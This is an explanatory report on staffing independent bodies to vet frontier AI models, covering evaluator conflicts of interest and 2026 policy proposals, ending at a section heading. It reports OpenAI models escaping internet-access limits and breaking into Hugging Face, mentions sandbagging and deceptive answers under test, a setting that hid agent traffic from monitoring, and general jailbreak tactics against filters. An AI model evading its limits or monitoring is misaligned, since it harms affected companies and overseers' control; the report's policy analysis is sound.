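# Who can staff an independent body that vets AI models? Conflicts of interest among developers, governments and outside evaluators

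## What is model vetting, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

Model vetting means examining an AI model and its developer's safeguards to judge whether the model is safe enough to use or release. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So far, developers have done most of this vetting themselves. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

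*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several proposals from 2026 would have someone other than the developer examine frontier models. Each needs evaluators, the people or organisations that examine the models, who have no reason to favour a particular result. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator such a reason. It counts even if the evaluator doesn't act on it, because outsiders can often see the tie but rarely the motive.

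### What an evaluator does

Capability tests measure what a model could do if misused. An evaluator sets the model tasks in, say, virology or computer intrusion, scores the results and compares them with a threshold above which the developer has promised extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes such tests as the usual first stage of a developer's risk assessment, before checks on safeguards. The tests are hard to design because a quiz on pathogens may measure only knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than real skill at attack. The work therefore requires a biologist or a security specialist, as well as someone skilled in elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. An evaluator can start with access to an API, the interface through which outside software sends prompts to a model.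 But a model's refusals to answer dangerous questions conceal its capabilities, so the evaluator will often want a version without those refusals. Some models may also underperform on purpose ("sandbagging"), and detecting that can require examining their internal workings.

To test safeguards, evaluators need the model with its protections switched on, as customers will use it. The tester acts as an attacker and may wear the model down over a long conversation, reword a refused request, or write a chemical's name in an unusual notation to get past a filter. The work takes skills similar to those of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their computer systems. Results depend heavily on the tester's ingenuity, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that even expert teams may miss a new line of attack. A clean result therefore means that these testers found no way past the safeguards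 in the time they had.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewing one is mostly desk work. The reviewer follows the argument from test results to conclusion, looking for unstated assumptions, circular reasoning, and places where the developer has treated a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. The reviewer needs test records, risk analyses and the company's rules for deciding on a release, along with experience of safety arguments in general. Because the documents describe how safeguards should work, a reviewer who never works with the system directly cannot tell whether they actually do.

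Inspection of internal practice is meant to address that gap. The evaluator works inside the company, tests its live systems, interviews its staff and reads its records, then checks each source against the others. Charnock and colleagues report that during a three-week inspection at Anthropic in March 2026, the evaluation group METR found that changing a single software setting would remove an AI agent's traffic from the company's monitoring entirely. An evaluator with only API access would have been unlikely to notice this. Such inspections require engineers who can navigate an unfamiliar company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues think that inspecting alignment, the methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with what its developer intends, may take expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior researchers.

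### Why public information is not enough

An evaluator who relied on public products and published reports would need no favours from any developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why such an evaluator could not do the whole job. Published reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot know whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The authors expect the problem to grow, for four reasons:

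- Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, and nobody can test those through the public product.
- Criminals and hostile states already misuse AI, so developers have legitimate grounds for keeping some safety details secret, such as their analysis of biological weapons threats.
- Systems in which several models interact produce answers that reveal little about how the system arrived at them.
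- More capable models may give deceptive answers or hold back under test.

A later incident confirmed the point about internal systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so an evaluator who waited for a public release could not have examined them.

Even an examiner with privileged access can be misled if that access covers too little. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an examiner is right about the item examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer's flagship product may be well controlled while a research model with wider permissions runs elsewhere in the company. A filter may change the week after the test. A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a badly guarded store and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to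 examine whole companies. They define an audit as a third-party examination, with deep and secure access to non-public information, that verifies a developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving vetting to the developer's own staff, even though they already have the necessary access. A close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts, and a company racing to release a product also decides how much caution is enough, which puts its safety team under pressure to narrow tests or sign off early. Outsiders who work with several developers can also compare them and pass good practice from one to another. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States, who found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. This shows that outside testing can be useful, but it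 doesn't show that the developers' own staff would have missed the same problems, and it covers only tests the companies had agreed to.

The authors also have an interest, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect more work if auditing became routine. That doesn't invalidate their argument, and the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts part of it. The Forum agrees that outsiders bring independent methods and fresh perspectives, but holds that they can only complement a developer's internal processes.

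### Setting the standard, testing, deciding and accrediting

Debate about who should vet AI models tends to treat four jobs as one. The first is to set the standard, which means deciding which risks count and how much risk is too much. The second is to test the model. The third is to decide, based on the results, whether the model may be released. The fourth is to accredit the evaluator, which means confirming that it is competent and impartial, and continuing to check.

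A law can make testing compulsory and still leave the release decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre (called CAISI until 2026), would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute notes that the requirement would have force only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up.

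Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose dividing vetting among separate institutions. Lawmakers and standards bodies write the rules but conduct no evaluations. Evaluators produce findings that are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. Another body approves the evaluators and reviews their work, but runs no evaluations itself. Kalkar and colleagues reason that people who check their own rules or certify their own staff have an incentive to find them satisfactory. They acknowledge that this division requires more institutions to staff, several of which do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

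The separation also affects how much a conflict matters. A developer's former engineer can do limited damage when helping to run a test under someone else's direction, with the results on record, but is a much bigger worry when deciding alone whether the model ships.

An organisation can take part in testing a model without controlling the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and appear as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the paper found no record of Kenya running the models. Similarly, an outside expert who writes questions for a developer to run has no say over which version of the model answers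 them or what the developer publishes.

### Third parties and independence

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model. A second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the model, such as a bank that tests it before buying. A third-party assessment is done by someone who neither developed the model nor has an interest in using it. By these definitions, a government that buys a model for its own agencies is a second party for that purchase, even if another of its offices claims to test models on the public's behalf.

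Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third parties as individuals outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which might include a colleague from another department. The Frontier Model Forum would let "sufficiently independent" internal assessors do some of the work that developers otherwise give to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues reject internal audit departments as too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. Of the three, only this last position excludes people whose salaries the developer pays. Excluding them avoids their conflicts of interest but may leave the work to outsiders who lack the data, a tradeoff Kim and colleagues also note.

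Independence requires more than being outside the company. Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact, where nothing improper sways the evaluator's judgement, from independence in appearance, where a reasonable person who knew all the evaluator's ties would see no cause for doubt. An evaluator can have either one without the other. A tester who holds the developer's shares may still report every failure, while a firm that meets every formal requirement may soften its report because it wants next year's contract. When the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, took comments on AI accountability, some respondents warned that formal and actual independence may diverge once auditors become "captured" by those who pay them (*Ecosystem Requirements*, 2024). Rules on independence mostly govern appearance because ties, unlike states of mind, leave a record.

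Adan and colleagues add practical conditions for independence. An evaluator must be able to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It must also be able to repeat its tests and keep working over time. An evaluator that cannot rerun a disputed test has to rely on someone else's account of the result.

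### Six kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example in AI vetting |
|---|---|
| Money and shares | A tester owns stock in the developer whose new model she is examining. |
| Past or hoped-for jobs | A reviewer plans to apply to the developer's safety team next year. |
| Dependence on the developer for access | A research group expects to lose early access to the next model if its report embarrasses the company. |
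| Personal ties | An inspector shares a flat with the engineer who built the monitoring system under inspection. |
| Political control | A minister who wants the country's AI industry to win a race can dismiss the head of the testing agency. |
| Prior commitment to a cause or conclusion | An evaluator has campaigned for a ban on such models, or against all regulation of them, before seeing any results. |

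Financial ties are the easiest conflicts of interest to identify, and they are common in this field. Writing in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in AI companies. Many of those companies were still private at the time, which made it hard for former employees to sell their shares at short notice.

Dependence on access can influence evaluators even if they take no money and nobody censors them. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier account of how researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access to it.

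Political control and prior commitment are harder to define. Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal (withdrawal from a case) can manage financial conflicts, and they call for more research on political and ideological ones. They accept that evaluators will have opinions, but ask that those opinions not determine the findings in advance. That standard is sensible but hard to enforce, since almost anyone who knows frontier models well has a view on how dangerous they are. Bias can also be unintentional, shaping what experts notice and which evidence they pursue.

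A conflict of interest can bias an evaluator for or against the developer. An evaluator with shares in a rival, or a reputation built on predicting disaster, has a reason to be harsh.

### Why skill and access both lead back to developers

The people with the most relevant skills have mostly worked for developers, and developers mostly control access to their models. NTIA reported in 2024 that talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, citing one of them, Anthropic. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies building the models. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. They cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. These are informed judgements rather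 than head counts, but they agree even though they come from people with different interests in the answer.

The shortage is probably less severe for capability testing than for inspecting a developer's alignment work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers turn to outsiders for biosecurity expertise and for tests that involve classified knowledge, so a vetting body could look for some of its capability testers in places that depend little on AI companies. Inspecting alignment work, by contrast, requires the deepest access and the people developers most want to employ.

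Developers still give outside evaluators access to their models largely as a favour. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, describes several companies as having "voluntarily" let outside groups test models before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators often get limited model access and information, and little time. A law could give evaluators a right to access, which would leave them with less to fear from publishing bad news, but it would not increase the number of people able to use that access.

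In their study of embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues judge that banning everyone with a past tie to a developer would likely be "both impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the expertise. NTIA also noted in 2024 that demand for evaluators who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed the supply, while looser standards might bring in more evaluators but make their audits less useful.

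## Which vetting bodies have been proposed, and who would run them?

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then opened it to the public in July after tests with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) recounts both episodes and quotes Hassabis calling the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". By mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to the most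 dangerous ones.

The 2026 proposals for who should run a body that vets AI models range from a private organisation that developers set up themselves to a new cabinet department.

### An industry-funded body under federal supervision

The best-known plan came on July 14 from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses people who work in securities and resolves disputes. It is funded by its members' fees and operates under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

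Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rule could cover models from any country, including those whose weights anyone can download. The body would define frontier models by minimum scores on a group of benchmarks, and models below those scores would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

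Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money because the body would need a large budget to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing power. It would run national security tests with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's research laboratories. It could also encourage a market of third-party auditors to help. The plan would draw on all the available pools of staff, including people developers might otherwise hire.

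Developers would have the most influence at the start. Hassabis would have the body write its first tests in consultation with them, and only later develop the skill to write tests they haven't seen. Unseen tests matter because, as he notes, a developer that knows the questions can tune its model to them. But the early tests would have to prove the scheme sound before it became compulsory, and the plan leaves open who would judge whether they had.

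Hassabis told Axios that he imagines a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He did not say who would appoint the members.

FINRA similarly requires its public governors to outnumber those who represent the industry, so the brokers who pay for the organisation cannot outvote everyone else. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a public majority is enough. They describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For example, a professor might join as a public member and two years later begin advising a fund that invests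 in AI companies. Public members would still hold a majority on paper, but one of them would now have a reason to favour the industry.

The risk is probably greater for an AI board than for a brokers' board. Brundage and colleagues noted that many frontier AI experts already own shares in AI companies, and a board of prize-winning computer scientists would come from the same professional community. Having members disclose their ties regularly, and reclassifying a seat whenever those ties change, would reduce the problem, but someone outside the board would have to do the reclassifying.

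Hassabis's idea quickly attracted support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, among its endorsers, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal that followed the same template and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes the Treasury's version as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. A single member of the administration would therefore oversee the body, whereas FINRA is overseen by a commission, the SEC.

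### A Standards Authority without the government

The federal version stalled before it produced an institution, because the White House's draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

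On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

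The Authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's testing centre, which the 2026 plans call by its older name, CAISI, already does some of this work. According to 李, some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add tests of their own. If they prevail, the Authority will have to compete with CAISI, and with the auditors it certifies, for the same small group of specialists.

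The list of possible leaders includes both political figures and technical experts. For chief executive, chair and other posts, the group discussed Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the kind of person the companies want than of who will serve.

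The two scientific candidates show how hard it is to find an expert without ties. METR could seek certification from a body advised by Barnes, its chief executive, unless Barnes gave up one of the roles or stayed out of the decision. This would combine testing with accreditation, which Kalkar and colleagues want separate institutions to handle. Christiano would advise on standards for OpenAI while sitting on its foundation's board, and he also has a connection to the government centre. Both may be excellent choices for their skill, but neither would meet a strict test of appearing independent.

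The Authority has no legal backing, and its founders have not said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. Its membership is also unsettled. The first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, although the standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the three founders could write rules that keep rivals out. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The companies' best defence is that they turned to this plan only after the White House told them to agree on standards first.

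### Private evaluators with a government licence

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license private evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire at least one.

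The draft would put CAISI in charge of licensing, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the centre would have $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers, and could pay critical technical experts more than the usual federal scale allows. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts the centre's existing appropriation at $15 million. The office defends the use of private evaluators by arguing that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the developers. That may be true, but under the draft they would also have to win clients from among the companies they examine.

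An IVO could not stop a release under this draft. It could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to the attorneys general of states that had opted in, and they could ask a court for an injunction.

On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a revised version of these provisions, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official too.

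The bill would require fewer developers to hire an IVO than the June draft would have. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety plan. A competent third party could do that audit without a licence if neither company had a financial interest in the other and the fee did not depend on the result. This lighter duty for mid-sized developers would reserve the scarcest evaluators for the companies with the largest budgets.

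A licensed IVO would have a broader job than an auditor who checks compliance. It would judge whether the developer's safety plan, monitoring and precautions were good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Applying this test takes different expertise from breaking a model's safeguards.

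The process has fixed steps:

- At least once every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to negotiate the wording before the government sees it.
- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any weaknesses.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
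- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Only the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the new bill. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement, so the final decision would rest with a politician who might have heard from both the IVO and the company's allies in government.

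The bill goes further than most proposals in dealing with evaluators' conflicts of interest. An organisation could obtain a licence only if it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It would have to report its funding sources, check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry, and describe the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work. Subcontractors would face the same rules. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a change compromised the organisation's independence. The same would apply if models the organisation had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. This rule would give an IVO a reason to report weaknesses even if it might lose a client by doing so.

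But Congress would leave the meaning of independence to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. If the regulations disqualified groups for any recent job at a developer, or for any dependence on free access to models, they might exclude most of the groups that can do the work now. If they disqualified groups only for current shares and board seats, nearly all of those groups might qualify.

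The bill seems to allow for a shortage of IVOs. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no organisation were both independent and large enough, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what threatened their independence.

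In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues for this approach, which it has spent two years developing, so it is not a neutral judge. It wants the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the authority that sets the standard to be separate. It also wants independent verification organisations (IVOs) to use their own tools to examine the models directly. Fathom has praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations without fixing one testing method in law. States have little experience with the approach so far. Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

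The bill's prospects are uncertain. On September 9, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Eight days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities elected to both houses in November 2026. The bill has three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, which gives it a better chance than most of surviving the change, though President Trump could still veto it.

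### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Both companies published plans in June 2026, around the time of the Great American AI Act draft. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework rests on the view that "self-assessment is not enough". As Fathom describes it, CAISI would set the safety outcomes, and qualified independent evaluators would carry out the assessments under standards and licences. Developers would pay into a common pool, and safeguards would stop them from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The government could block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the agency he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

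In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was weaker on several of these points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

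Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would not need a licence under Anthropic's draft. The difference between registration and licensing could matter more to the quality of vetting than anything else in the draft. Registration identifies evaluators to the government, whereas licensing requires an official to decide beforehand that an evaluator is competent and independent, and allows the licence to be revoked later. Under the draft, a developer could apparently choose a friendly evaluator from the register without any official having assessed that evaluator's fitness for the job.

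The government's power to intervene would also be narrower than in the June framework. It would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards. If the government has to go to court first, a dangerous model could already be in use by the time a judge rules.

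Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft bill would make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, telling Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". After safety advocates objected, the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that his staff had written the text at the request of some congressional offices, that they had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it. His account leaves it unclear which version Anthropic would support if Congress took up the subject again.

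OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less power than Anthropic's framework. Developers would hire their own third-party auditors, and there would be no licensed corps of evaluators with special rules on conflicts of interest. CAISI would set the audit method but not the acceptable level of risk, and the government could advise against a release but not block it. This account also comes from Fathom, which calls the plan the weakest of those it compared on keeping the tester separate from the developer. The plan would still let officials see more than they do today, by giving them continuous information about the most sensitive work, including powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself.

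### A government office with the power to say no

Two senators would give more of the authority to federal officials. Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and outlaw the most powerful systems. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office that could block a model's release, according to Gadinis.

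An official with this power could act on bad results without a developer's cooperation, but would still need people who could run the tests and understand them. A pause would give a new department time to recruit before the next generation of models arrived. It might also make experienced engineers easier to hire if developers had less work for them, although companies that expected the pause to end would have good reason to keep their staff.

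Gadinis objects that the president could dismiss the head of any such office at will, which he infers from a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. His objection also applies to the Treasury plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would do the assessments, but the objection would still apply to the Act's officials because they also serve the president.

### Two ways to cut the tie between money and standards

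The other plans mostly try to limit conflicts of interest inside a body that developers pay for or a government department. Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work so that no single body has to be free of every conflict. Two of them have done technical work in government, Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

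One proposal would separate three functions, each with its own source of money. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI systems, so that all evaluators could use the same tools and produce comparable results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that specialises in civil rights.

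A developer could gain a great deal of influence over what counts as a pass by paying the people who define it, but little by helping to pay for a secure computer cluster. The same division could apply to the work of developers' employees. Nguyen and colleagues would have companies lend engineers to build the shared equipment, but would keep them away from the verdicts. A loaned engineer who designed the testing software could still leave a weakness in it that favoured their employer, so somebody independent would have to check the tools.

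The design is less precise about who would pay the evaluators. It does call for developers to sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to models that only the developers' own staff use. A company then could not quietly withdraw funding or access after a bad report. The proposal compares the alternative, in which companies fund their own evaluators, to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated.

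To build staff over the long term, Nguyen and colleagues also propose stable careers, scholarships in return for years of public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that keep an evaluator's job from being "a waystation to frontier company employment". None of these measures would produce experienced staff by the time a new body opened, so borrowing developers' engineers looks central to the plan in the early years, even though the proposal presents it alongside the new recruits. Nguyen and colleagues add that early findings should be treated as provisional because the science of frontier evaluation is not yet settled.

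Gadinis has the opposite worry, that the government is the threat to independence. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up its first version in London in 1973, and Gadinis describes it as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its organisers separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members now worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

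An AI board on this pattern would write the requirements for developers, and a separate group of auditors would check whether developers had met them. Gadinis thinks the written standard is what is missing. California had just begun to register AI auditors when he wrote, and he asked what standard they would inspect against.

This arrangement works well for preventing conflicts of interest among the people who write the standard. A former engineer at a developer could join the board after giving up every tie, and neither a company nor a president could cut that engineer's pay over an unwelcome rule. It also needs few people, which suits a field with few experts. It works less well for auditors. Companies generally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and if an AI company did the same, the conflict would return when the auditor had to decide whether the company's model meets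 the standard.

The change in accounting also depended on outside pressure. The board wanted its rules accepted in American markets, and the SEC would not allow that while the board's founders controlled it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning resembles the board of 1973, and it might change in the same way, but only if a regulator or a large group of customers refused its certificates until the founders gave up control. The change took 28 years in accounting, and AI developers expect to release several generations of models in a fraction of that time.

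### The proposals compared

A dash marks a point that remains open.

| Proposal | Who appoints the leaders | Who employs the testers | Who pays | Is testing compulsory? | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body | — (most of the board would be independent) | The body itself, working with federal agencies, National Labs and outside auditors | Mostly industry | Voluntary at first; later a condition of US release | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would bar US release |
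| Treasury plan | — (the body would report to a Treasury official) | — | Industry, if it follows FINRA | — | — |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A working group from the founding companies is considering candidates | Outside auditors; the Authority's own role is undecided | — | No law requires it | — |
| Great American AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary appoints CAISI's director | Licensed private IVOs | Developers hire the IVOs; Congress and fees fund CAISI | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | A court, if an attorney general asks for an injunction |
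| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary | Licensed private IVOs | Developers hire the IVOs | Yes, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Anthropic's June framework | — | Licensed independent evaluators | A common pool | Yes | The government, based on outside assessments |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | — (Commerce would keep the register) | Registered private evaluators, with no licence | Developers may pay | Yes, periodically | The government, if it convinces a court that the risk is imminent |
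| OpenAI's blueprint | — | Auditors whom developers choose | Developers | Developers would retain an auditor | Nobody outside the company; the government could only advise |
| Sanders's plan | The president, with the Senate's consent, as for any cabinet department | — | — | — | A pause would stop development until the new agency was in place |
| Thune's plan | — (the president could dismiss the head) | — | — | — | The new office |
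| Three-way split by Nguyen and colleagues | — | Public-interest institutions | Non-industry money for standards; industry for shared test equipment | — (agreements would guarantee access) | — |
| Accounting-board model by Gadinis | Regulators could veto board members | Separate auditors | A foundation pays the people who write the standard | — | — |

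## Can developers' own employees do the vetting?

A developer's engineers know how they trained a model, which safeguards they added and where earlier versions failed. An outsider needs time to learn as much and may not know what to ask for. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials also say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluate what models can do. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, although a White House official made a similar point to Curi.

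Each company now checks its own models, which is the simplest arrangement. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended this approach in September 2026. He argued that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and faces significant liability if it doesn't. But the same incentives didn't prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. A developer also becomes liable only after harm has occurred, and only if a victim can trace the harm to the company.

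Employees could instead examine a rival's models, which AI companies have tried once on a significant scale. Or a regulator could appoint them as delegates, authorised to examine their own employer's product and make findings on the regulator's behalf. Aviation regulators have used delegates for decades.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

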